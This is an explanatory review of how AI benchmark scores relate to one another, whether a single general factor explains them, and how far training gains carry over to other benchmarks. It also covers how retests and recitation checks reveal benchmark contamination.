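A buyer may care less about how many factors there are than about whether one group of benchmarks adds information beyond a general score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined this for economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. The study used a snapshot from 6 July 2026 of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, whose operator runs every model in the same harness.

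Zhu analysed 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting, and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval (professional tasks, scored by comparing two models' work), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks in a computer's command line), τ²-Bench (tasks that require tools) and τ³-Banking (banking procedures with many steps). The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

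The benchmarks were strongly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept one factor because the first eigenvalue was above the value for random data (9.53 against 1.79) and the second was below it (0.91 against 1.57). Zhu also extracted three factors to see how the benchmarks would group, although none of the counting rules supported that number. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

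Release date accounted for about half of the variation in this factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. This was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set, so the paper reports the hypothesis as failed. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to +33 points, which is too wide to show whether there was a drop at all. With only one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24 points.

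Developers improve their models over time, so removing the date trend also removes real progress. The adjusted analysis examines how models differ on the benchmarks apart from how new they are. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

The four economic benchmarks did group together in the version with three factors, where each had a loading of at least 0.50 on the same factor. But a general knowledge test had a loading of 0.69 on that factor and a set of difficult coding tasks had 0.82, both higher than the loadings of two of the economic benchmarks. "Agentic work" would describe the factor at least as well as "economic". Zhu treats the grouping as a hypothesis to test on new data.

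In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining 11, fitting the method on four fifths of the configurations and testing it on the rest. With ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients, the average of the 11 scores alone explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%.

In standardised units, the squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The first factor alone explained only 11%, so the largest factor in an analysis can be a much worse general score than a plain average.

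The result reversed with random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. The three factors then did worse than the average on all four benchmarks, and the squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted the hidden scores more accurately. This is reasonable because flexible methods easily fit noise with only 96 configurations. But the plan did not specify a method, so the advantage of several factors is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

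The two tests are compatible, because a pattern has to be large to count as a factor in a sample of 96, but even a small one can improve predictions. Better prediction also doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks too, by slightly more on average, and the three economic benchmarks that remained visible could help predict the fourth. Zhu did not try the harder test of hiding all four at once. A buyer can see most of the differences between these models from a general score, but would miss some that the separate scores show.

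### Combining scores into one number

The simplest general score is the average. In the invented table, A and B both average 70%, so the average does not show that A is 30 points better at algebra and B is 30 points better at medicine. Benchmarks on which models' scores are far apart also have more influence on how the models rank by average. Analysts can prevent this by standardising the scores on each benchmark before averaging, but then a model's result depends on which other models are in the table.

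Ranking the models on each benchmark and averaging the ranks avoids the problem of different scales, but the comparison between two models then depends on which other models are included. A and B tie because each comes first twice and second twice. Suppose we add a model E that scores 70% in algebra, between A and B, and 40% on everything else. B drops to third in algebra, so A moves ahead overall, although neither model's answers have changed.

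Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a multi-task benchmark as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that a third candidate should not affect the order of two others. Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the models' rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter. A developer can get a stable ranking by choosing tasks that rank models similarly, but each extra task then adds little new information.

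The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different approach, which also allows for models that have taken different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out its basic formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α(C − D) is 1, the expected score is 73%, and if it is 2, 88%. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now also uses Bayesian modelling, which provides a measure of uncertainty.

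The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable. In September 2026, it had found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

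Whether those steps are comparable depends on the formula, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

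If someone divides a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts about twice as much in the fit, though the questions are the same. Including several benchmarks similar to SWE-bench would therefore make the index favor models that are good at resolving software issues. The formula also assumes that each model has a single capability, which the method's developers acknowledge is false. They defend the formula on the grounds that, once fitted, it explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

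The formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from Epoch AI, calls the second dimension of its data "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

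### Predicting a score and raising it

A general factor makes it possible to estimate unmeasured scores. Suppose scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 across models, and developers have not trained for either benchmark. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the first should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on the second. This estimate is rough, with a typical error of 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 1 standard deviation for guessing the average.

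If a developer trains an existing model on tasks like those in the first benchmark until its score there rises by one standard deviation, the correlation does not imply that its score on the second will rise by 0.73 standard deviations. The correlation describes differences between models that vary in size, data and age together, and the developer has changed only one thing. Similarly, people with large vocabularies tend to do well in other mental tests, but memorising a list of words for a vocabulary test does not make someone better at arithmetic.

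In the factor equation, training can raise the factor, which raises the score on every benchmark that loads on it, or it can raise only the remainder for one benchmark. That benchmark's score goes up either way, and you cannot tell which happened from loadings estimated on other models.

In Burnell and colleagues' data, larger models tended to do better on all three factors. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, however, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). The smallest GPT-3 model, ada, scored −0.51 on the language modelling factor and its instruction-tuned relative scored −4.00, though their reasoning scores were almost the same. These models date from 2020 to 2022, and the larger ones did not show such a drop, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models.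 Still, the data show that benchmark scores can rise together with scale and diverge under a particular kind of training.

A table with one set of scores per model doesn't show whether training for one benchmark improves scores on others. Developers have been training with benchmarks in mind for years, yet in Zhu's July 2026 snapshot every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. This is a serious argument that such training carries over, because otherwise the correlations should have weakened by now. But developers rarely train for only one benchmark. A company that can afford more data and computation for mathematics can usually afford more for coding and science as well, and its scores would then rise together even if nothing carried over between the subjects.

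The correlations are still useful for checking a claim like the one for Qwen3-Coder. A reader can compare its score on SWE-bench Verified with the score its results on unrelated benchmarks would predict. A score far above the prediction would suggest that something specific to that benchmark raised it. To find out whether such a gain carries over, researchers have to train a model on one kind of task and test it on other kinds before and after the training.

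## Training experiments on whether gains carry over to other benchmarks

In a training experiment, researchers test a model on the same benchmarks, in the same setup, before and after further training. Both versions have the same size, age and initial training, so these cannot explain a difference in their scores.

The benchmarks should vary in how closely they resemble the training tasks. For a model trained to fix bugs in a few Python projects, the most similar test is new bugs from those projects, followed by bugs in other projects, other coding tasks such as completing a half-written function, and tasks outside coding such as physics questions. Gains that extend to less similar tasks can support broader claims of improvement.

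Two experiments on coding from 2026 point in opposite directions.

### Seven models tuned for SWE-bench

Shibaev and colleagues took seven public models that other teams had tuned for SWE-bench and compared each with its starting model. Those teams had reported that the tuning raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points.

Three of the four other tests use a single version of Django. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so a model that has really improved at working with code should do better on these tests. The three tests cover 359 methods, which are functions that belong to a class. In method generation, the model gets a description of the method and the rest of the file, and writes the method. In method completion, it gets the file up to the middle of the method and writes the remaining lines. In program repair, it gets a file with one faulty method and the error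 output from Django's tests, and must find and fix the fault. An answer counts as correct if it passes Django's own tests for that method. The fourth test consists of 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

The table shows the change from the starting model in percentage points.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
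|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

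Outside SWE-bench, scores fell 18 times and rose 10 times, and Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the tuning did not carry over. The count alone is weak evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because four of the models share a starting point, so the changes are not independent.

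The separate columns are more informative. Scores for method generation rose for six of the seven models, while those for completion and repair each fell for six. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a change on 359 methods has a standard error of about 2.6 points. None of the rises in method generation reaches two standard errors, so they are only a consistent hint of improvement. Five of the falls in repair and three of those in completion are at least that large. It is odd that repair fell most, because correcting a faulty method seems closer to resolving an issue than writing a new method does.

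Answer format explains part of the declines. When a tuned model failed a Django task that its starting model had solved, 47% of the failures were formatting or parsing errors. SWE-agent-LM-7B wrapped its code in tags, as it had been trained to do for agent tasks, and the grading software could not run it. The 32B model trained on the same data mostly used the requested format. Shibaev and colleagues identify SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B as the two models that sometimes failed to follow instructions. Without those two, there were 11 falls and 9 rises.

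The tests also left out the agent software that the models had learned to use. In a side experiment on method generation, Shibaev and colleagues ran two of the tuned models and their starting models in the SWE-agent harness, with a limit of ten steps. The tuned 7B model scored 24.5% against 0% for its starting model, and the tuned 32B model scored 39.6% against 8.6%. The tuning had therefore helped on a task it did not include, as long as the model worked in the harness. But the harness itself gave no advantage on this task, since the tuned 32B model reached 63.5% with 75 steps, about the same as its starting model had scored with no harness.

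In the side experiment, the 7B starting model wrote 53% of the methods correctly when asked directly but none in the harness. If it had as much trouble with the harness on SWE-bench, a good part of the later gain there came from learning to use the harness.

The seven models differ in many ways, so Shibaev and colleagues also ran training experiments. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 3,180 other Django methods, training a separate copy on each of the three tasks. They kept classes that inherit code from one another together in either the training set or the test set, so that no test method had a close relative in training. All six models improved on the task they were trained for, by 5 to 23 points. On the remaining tests, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in 5. Completion training raised the 7B model's completion score by 13 points but lowered its generation score by 33, mainly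 because the model had overfitted to the answer format. Repair training harmed other scores less, and both sizes became slightly better at generation.

All of these results come from one answer per question and one training run per model. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and most start from Qwen2.5-Coder, which dates from 2024. The experiment is good evidence that narrow tuning of such models can fail to improve related skills or can damage them, but it is much weaker evidence about large current models.

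### Six gains out of six

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) report the more optimistic result in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of the tasks the model had to change a real code repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce some result on the command line.

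The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, or zero if the work broke any existing test. Passing 3 of 12 checks earned 0.25, and passing all 12 while breaking one existing test earned zero. Partial credit matters because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same task and learns only from differences in reward. With a pass-or-fail reward and a 5% chance of success, eight attempts would all get the same reward 66% of the time.

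Mehta and colleagues then ran the trained model on six benchmarks and compared the results with scores for the original:

| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | 0.028 |
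| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) | 0.089 |

In DeepSWE, which is unrelated to the model DeepSWE-Preview, an agent adds new features to existing projects. In SWE-Marathon, an agent has up to ten hours to build a complete system. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good.

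Only the three Terminal-Bench gains are individually significant at the 5% level, and none would be after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. The pooled result is much stronger. Mehta and colleagues counted Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once, because one is a revision of the other, and found an average gain of 7.0 points with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0 (p = 0.0007). Their tests treat the two runs as independent samples, even though both versions of the model attempted the same tasks. The SWE-Bench Pro gain would probably be significant in a paired test, since 4.7 points is about 2.6 standard errors by the rule of thumb.

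Mehta and colleagues took two of the "before" scores from outside sources, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the DeepSWE score from that benchmark's leaderboard. When they ran the original model on DeepSWE in the same harness, it solved 30 tasks instead of 35. The gain over that lower baseline is significant (p = 0.008), so using the leaderboard score made the gain look smaller. But the five-task difference shows how far an outside score can be off, and they had no run of the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to check that score against. Without these two benchmarks, the pooled p-value is 0.02.

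Surge AI has an interest in showing that its training tasks work, but the researchers took precautions against selective reporting. They fixed the final checkpoint in advance, tuned no settings on any of the benchmarks, and state that they evaluated only these six. Four of the six came out after they had collected the training data, and two ran in harnesses the model had not used in training. However, the researchers trained the model only once and ran it once on each benchmark, so another training run could give noticeably different gains.

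### Why the two results differ

Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. On all six of Surge AI's benchmarks, the model works as an agent with a written specification, tools and a hidden grader, just as it did in training. In the JetBrains tests, apart from the side experiment, the model answers once without tools. In the side experiment, the tuned models had their harness and also beat their starting models on an unfamiliar task. Both sets of results would make sense if training as an agent helps with other agent work but does little for coding outside a harness.

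The training also differed. Mehta and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, on a model about 30 times the size of the largest one in the JetBrains study. They describe DeepSWE-Preview, one of the seven models in that study, as also trained by reinforcement learning alone. It is the only one of the seven whose scores rose more often than they fell, but it started from a newer model than the others, and none of its changes outside SWE-bench is clearly larger than noise.

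The easiest way to find out would be to run both versions of Kimi K2.7 Code on the four JetBrains tests. If the trained version did better at completion and repair without a harness, the explanation would have to be the model's size or training method rather than the tests. If it did no better, the training probably carries over only to agent work. Separating size from training method would require training the same model on the same coding tasks by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, several times each, and running every version with and without a harness.

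### Mathematics and games

For mathematics, researchers have already compared the two training methods. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics questions in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote out solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer for the smaller model to imitate. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the answer was right. These are some of the scores, in percent:

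| Benchmark | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting made-up content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

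Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved the model's performance on science questions. But supervised fine-tuning made it worse at coding and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved its coding and preserved its ability to follow instructions. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast among more than 20 public models, although those models also differ in ways other than training method.

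They summarise the results in a transferability index, the average relative gain on other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index is 80% on other reasoning tasks and 29% on tasks that need little reasoning. These figures can mislead, because most of the average gain on other reasoning tasks comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%. The index also becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. One fine-tuned model, whose AIME 2024 score rose by only three points, has an index of 742%.

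Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's writing much more than reinforcement learning did. When asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning model chose 14 tokens that ranked differently in the original model's predictions. The fine-tuned model chose 158, many of them words like "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematical solution. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate someone else's text, including its style, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens text that the model already produces.

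Ren and colleagues, cited in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that gains from supervised fine-tuning can carry over as well as those from reinforcement learning if the examples are good and the model goes through them several times. Wen and colleagues used that recipe to study the effect of the starting point. They gave the same mathematics training to two versions of the open model OLMo 3, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of initial training and the other after 4.9 trillion. The earlier version then scored 36.3% on the science benchmark GPQA, and the later one scored 29.8%.

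Scores on standard benchmarks were stable throughout this period, so they would not have revealed the difference between the two versions. Wen and colleagues picked the versions using a set of small trick tests. In one, the answers to a series of sums happen to run 1, 2, 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. A model that copies the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo 3's 32B model got 81% of such problems right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Because the researchers chose one version that did well on these tests and one that did badly, the gap on GPQA is larger than two random versions would typically show. Still, the gap means that gains from a training recipe may carry over with one starting model and not with another.

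Games are much less like ordinary benchmarks than mathematics is. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. For comparison, they used the same method to train one copy on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 coding problems. They tested the three trained models and the original on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and problems, with three attempts at each of 3,100 problems. The game-trained model got 63.5% right, compared with 62.3% for the mathematics-trained model, 59.0% for the code-trained model and 56.0% for the original.

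That order holds when the models can write up to 32,000 tokens per answer. With limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, mathematics training did better. On competition mathematics, game training made no clear difference (78.6% before, 78.4% after). On SWE-bench Verified, the score fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance. The researchers trained each version only once, so game training's 1.2-point lead over mathematics training might disappear if they repeated the experiment. The 7.4-point gain over the original model is more convincing, but a model can make a gain like that without reasoning better.

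### Format, access, habits and new skills

The original Qwen3.5-4B reached the length limit before finishing 22.6% of its Reasoning Gym answers, compared with 6.5% for the game-trained version. Assuming all unfinished answers were marked wrong, the original got 72% of its finished answers right and the trained version 68%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the trained version finished more of the hard problems. Even so, learning to finish within the limit could account for the whole gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that mathematics and code training also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so finishing more answers cannot be the only reason the three kinds of training had different effects.

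Learning the expected form of an answer can have an even larger effect. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) tested Qwen2.5's 7B base model, which has had no post-training, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 4.2% when the grader required a strict answer format and 61.8% when it accepted looser forms. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 93.6%. Measured from the strict score, the gain is 89 points, of which about 58 could come from presenting answers in the expected form. On harder contest problems, the looser rules raised the base model's score only from 0.2% to 4.8%, so most of its later gain to 47.9% must have another source.

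A similar effect probably explains the jump on the planning benchmark in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. Both training methods added more than 54 points there, though they used only mathematics. It is more plausible that the base model had been failing to give its answers in a usable form than that mathematics problems taught it so much about planning. Such a gain is useful, but a developer could often get it by changing the prompt or the grader.

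Training can also make a model use a skill it already has more often. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and compared correct rewards with flawed ones. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, by 24.1 when they rewarded only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer, and by 21.4 when they gave rewards at random.

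Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often worked through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code was above 90%. In the later version of the paper, they attribute the increase to the training method's limit on how far one update can change the probability of a token. They show that this limit can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are meaningless.

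Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* attributes much of the gain to this more frequent use of code. By a rough calculation, if code had appeared in 90% of the answers and nothing else had changed, the score would have risen from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is 8 of the 21 points. Even with code in every answer, the rise would have been under 12 points. Formatting may explain some of the rest, since rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, added 13.8 points.

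Other researchers suspect that the model is recalling memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how spurious rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling leaked answers. Consistent with this, spurious rewards had much less effect on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's training data ended, where the changes ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points and correct rewards had a clear advantage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), using training data its authors believe to be uncontaminated, finds instead that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens.

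Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from spurious rewards or got worse, so the effect depends on what the model learned earlier. A run with random rewards is a useful control when testing a training method on a Qwen model. Here, after subtracting the gain from random rewards, 7.7 of the 29.1 points can be credited to rewarding correct answers.

A third possibility is that the model picks up working habits useful for many tasks, which is how Mehta and colleagues explain their six gains. When the original Kimi model failed a DeepSWE task, it usually came close, and its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it failed 16 of 137 tests only because it wrote two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the specification said. In another task, the trained model had to write a decompression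 program with no reference program to compare against, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files. None of the training tasks involved compression, but all of them rewarded the model for meeting the whole specification and for finding its own way to check the result.

This explanation fits the pattern of gains, and it would also explain why the trained model needed fewer steps (a median of 98 instead of 150 on DeepSWE). The evidence for it is selective, though, because Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the original failed and the trained model solved, where one would expect to find careful work. They would have a stronger case if the same habits also appeared in tasks that both versions failed, and if someone had judged them without knowing which version was which. Their group's earlier work offers some indirect support, since training on office tasks, with no software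 engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

A model may also acquire a skill that it did not have. This is the hardest case to establish, because a model that fails a task once may still be able to do it. Researchers can check by giving the original model many attempts at the same problem. If it sometimes succeeds, training has probably made an existing solution more likely. Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that this accounts for much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In the GlyphBench experiment, the model trained on games scored higher than the model trained on mathematics on the first attempt, but not when a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts was right (74.2% against 74.7%).

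### Training on tasks like the test

To study new skills directly, Hassid and colleagues skipped the usual initial training on general text. They started with random parameters and trained models only on worked solutions to programming problems, about 100 billion tokens in all. A 14B model trained this way solved 51% of a LiveCodeBench set, compared with 60% for a model that had the full initial training and then the same fine-tuning. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, because the makers of the training data had filtered out problems that closely resembled the test. The model had learned contest programming with almost no other knowledge of the world.

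That skill did not extend to mathematics. Models trained from scratch on mathematics did not learn to program either, and the same was true of the models with full initial training. Hassid and colleagues see this as support for a more general argument about how developers make progress: when a difficult new benchmark appears, developers collect or generate many similar tasks and train on them, and within a year or so the scores are high. On this view, a model is good at many things because developers have trained it for each of them, and it will be weak at tasks nobody has trained it for. That would also explain how scores on different benchmarks can be strongly correlated even if little carries over between them.

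The experiment shows that such training can produce high scores, but not that it produced the scores of current models. It used only supervised fine-tuning, on one subject at a time, whereas developers mix many subjects and add reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues' mathematics-trained model gained 10.9 points on LiveCodeBench with reinforcement learning and lost 7.8 with supervised fine-tuning, so the choice of method may be why Hassid and colleagues saw no transfer. They also acknowledge that contest mathematics and programming need little knowledge of the world, which makes them unusually easy to learn from worked solutions alone.

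Developers can partly measure how well their own models' gains carry over by dividing their benchmarks into two groups before they start. They use the development benchmarks to choose data, settings and checkpoints, and run the unseen benchmarks only when the model is finished. *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully documented recipe for post-training open models, divided its benchmarks this way and removed training questions that overlapped with them. If a model gains ten points on the development benchmarks for mathematics but three on the unseen ones, and the two groups are about equally hard, most of the gain is specific to the benchmarks that guided the developer's choices.

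The split is less informative when the two groups of benchmarks are similar. SWE-Bench Pro can be unseen for a model developed on SWE-bench Verified, but a gain on it would still be a gain at resolving issues in code repositories. It helps to include unseen benchmarks that test a different kind of work, as the JetBrains group did with method completion. The unseen group also needs replacing from time to time, because benchmarks become development benchmarks once a developer uses their results to plan the next model.

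## Retests on new questions

Researchers can run training experiments only on models they can train, but they can change the test for a finished model, including a commercial one. They write new questions to the benchmark's original specification or alter the existing questions, then check how far scores fall and whether the models' ranking changes.

A lower score on new questions has three possible causes. The model may have memorised answers to the old questions. Its developers may have used the old scores to choose between versions so often that the final version suits those questions. Or the new questions may be harder. The old score overstated the model's ability in the first two cases but not in the third, where comparisons between models may still hold.

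### The ImageNet replication

The best-known retest comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested dozens of models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the new images. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

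Recht and colleagues split each fall into three parts:

original score − new score = fit to the old questions + difference in difficulty + chance

The first part covers both memorisation and repeated tuning. Chance explains little, because with 10,000 images it rarely moves a score by more than a point. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Developers of the newer models had had more time to tune against the same images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, those models should have fallen further and dropped in the ranking. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old ImageNet images came with 1.1 points on the new ones. The researchers also recovered the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images. They concluded that slightly harder images caused most of the fall.

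The models' stable ranking is better evidence for this than the size of their drops in accuracy, which depends on how the drops are measured. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for one of the weakest. But the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weak model's nearly doubled.

### Altered questions for language models

Two projects from 2024 applied the method to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. For GSM1k, the data company Scale AI had people write over a thousand new problems in the same style. Some models scored clearly lower on these, but the leading models' scores hardly fell. For GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark.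 Neither drop proves that the models had memorised the original problems, since awkward numbers and distracting remarks can also make a problem harder.

MaxxBench similarly retests current coding agents on altered versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Its makers changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the hidden tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. The paper treats these falls as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. But the two models' scores fell by similar amounts and their ranking stayed the same, as in the ImageNet replication, so the altered tasks may simply be harder. Testing a capable model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out would help settle this. If its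 score also fell by 13 points or more, difficulty would be the likely explanation.

Translation is another way to alter a question. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer models are better at transferring their abilities from one language to others. A model that improves in English usually improves in Swahili too, so a higher Swahili score doesn't establish better transfer. They therefore asked each question ten times in its source language and ten times in each of the others, and estimated the share of its source-language success rate that a model kept after translation. On ECLeKTic, which asks for facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, GPT-OSS 120B scored 25.4% on translated questions and GPT-OSS 20B scored 18.0%. But both kept about 82% of their source-language performance, so the larger model had more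 knowledge but was no better at transferring it between languages.

Across 20 models, newer ones transferred more on the two benchmarks that depend mainly on reasoning. The median share rose from 90% to 97% on mathematics problems and from 75% to 93% on a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro. Newer models showed no such progress on ECLeKTic. Bajpai and colleagues used a fitting procedure to choose which newer models to count as improved, but they got similar results when they divided the models strictly by date. They acknowledge that contamination could also explain the improvement. The translated questions are public, and a model trained on them in every language would appear to transfer perfectly.

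### Models that recite the test

A model writing out test material that nobody gave it is stronger evidence of a leak than a fall in scores, which is indirect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four open base models. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer matched. By that standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, and copied a typo, "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

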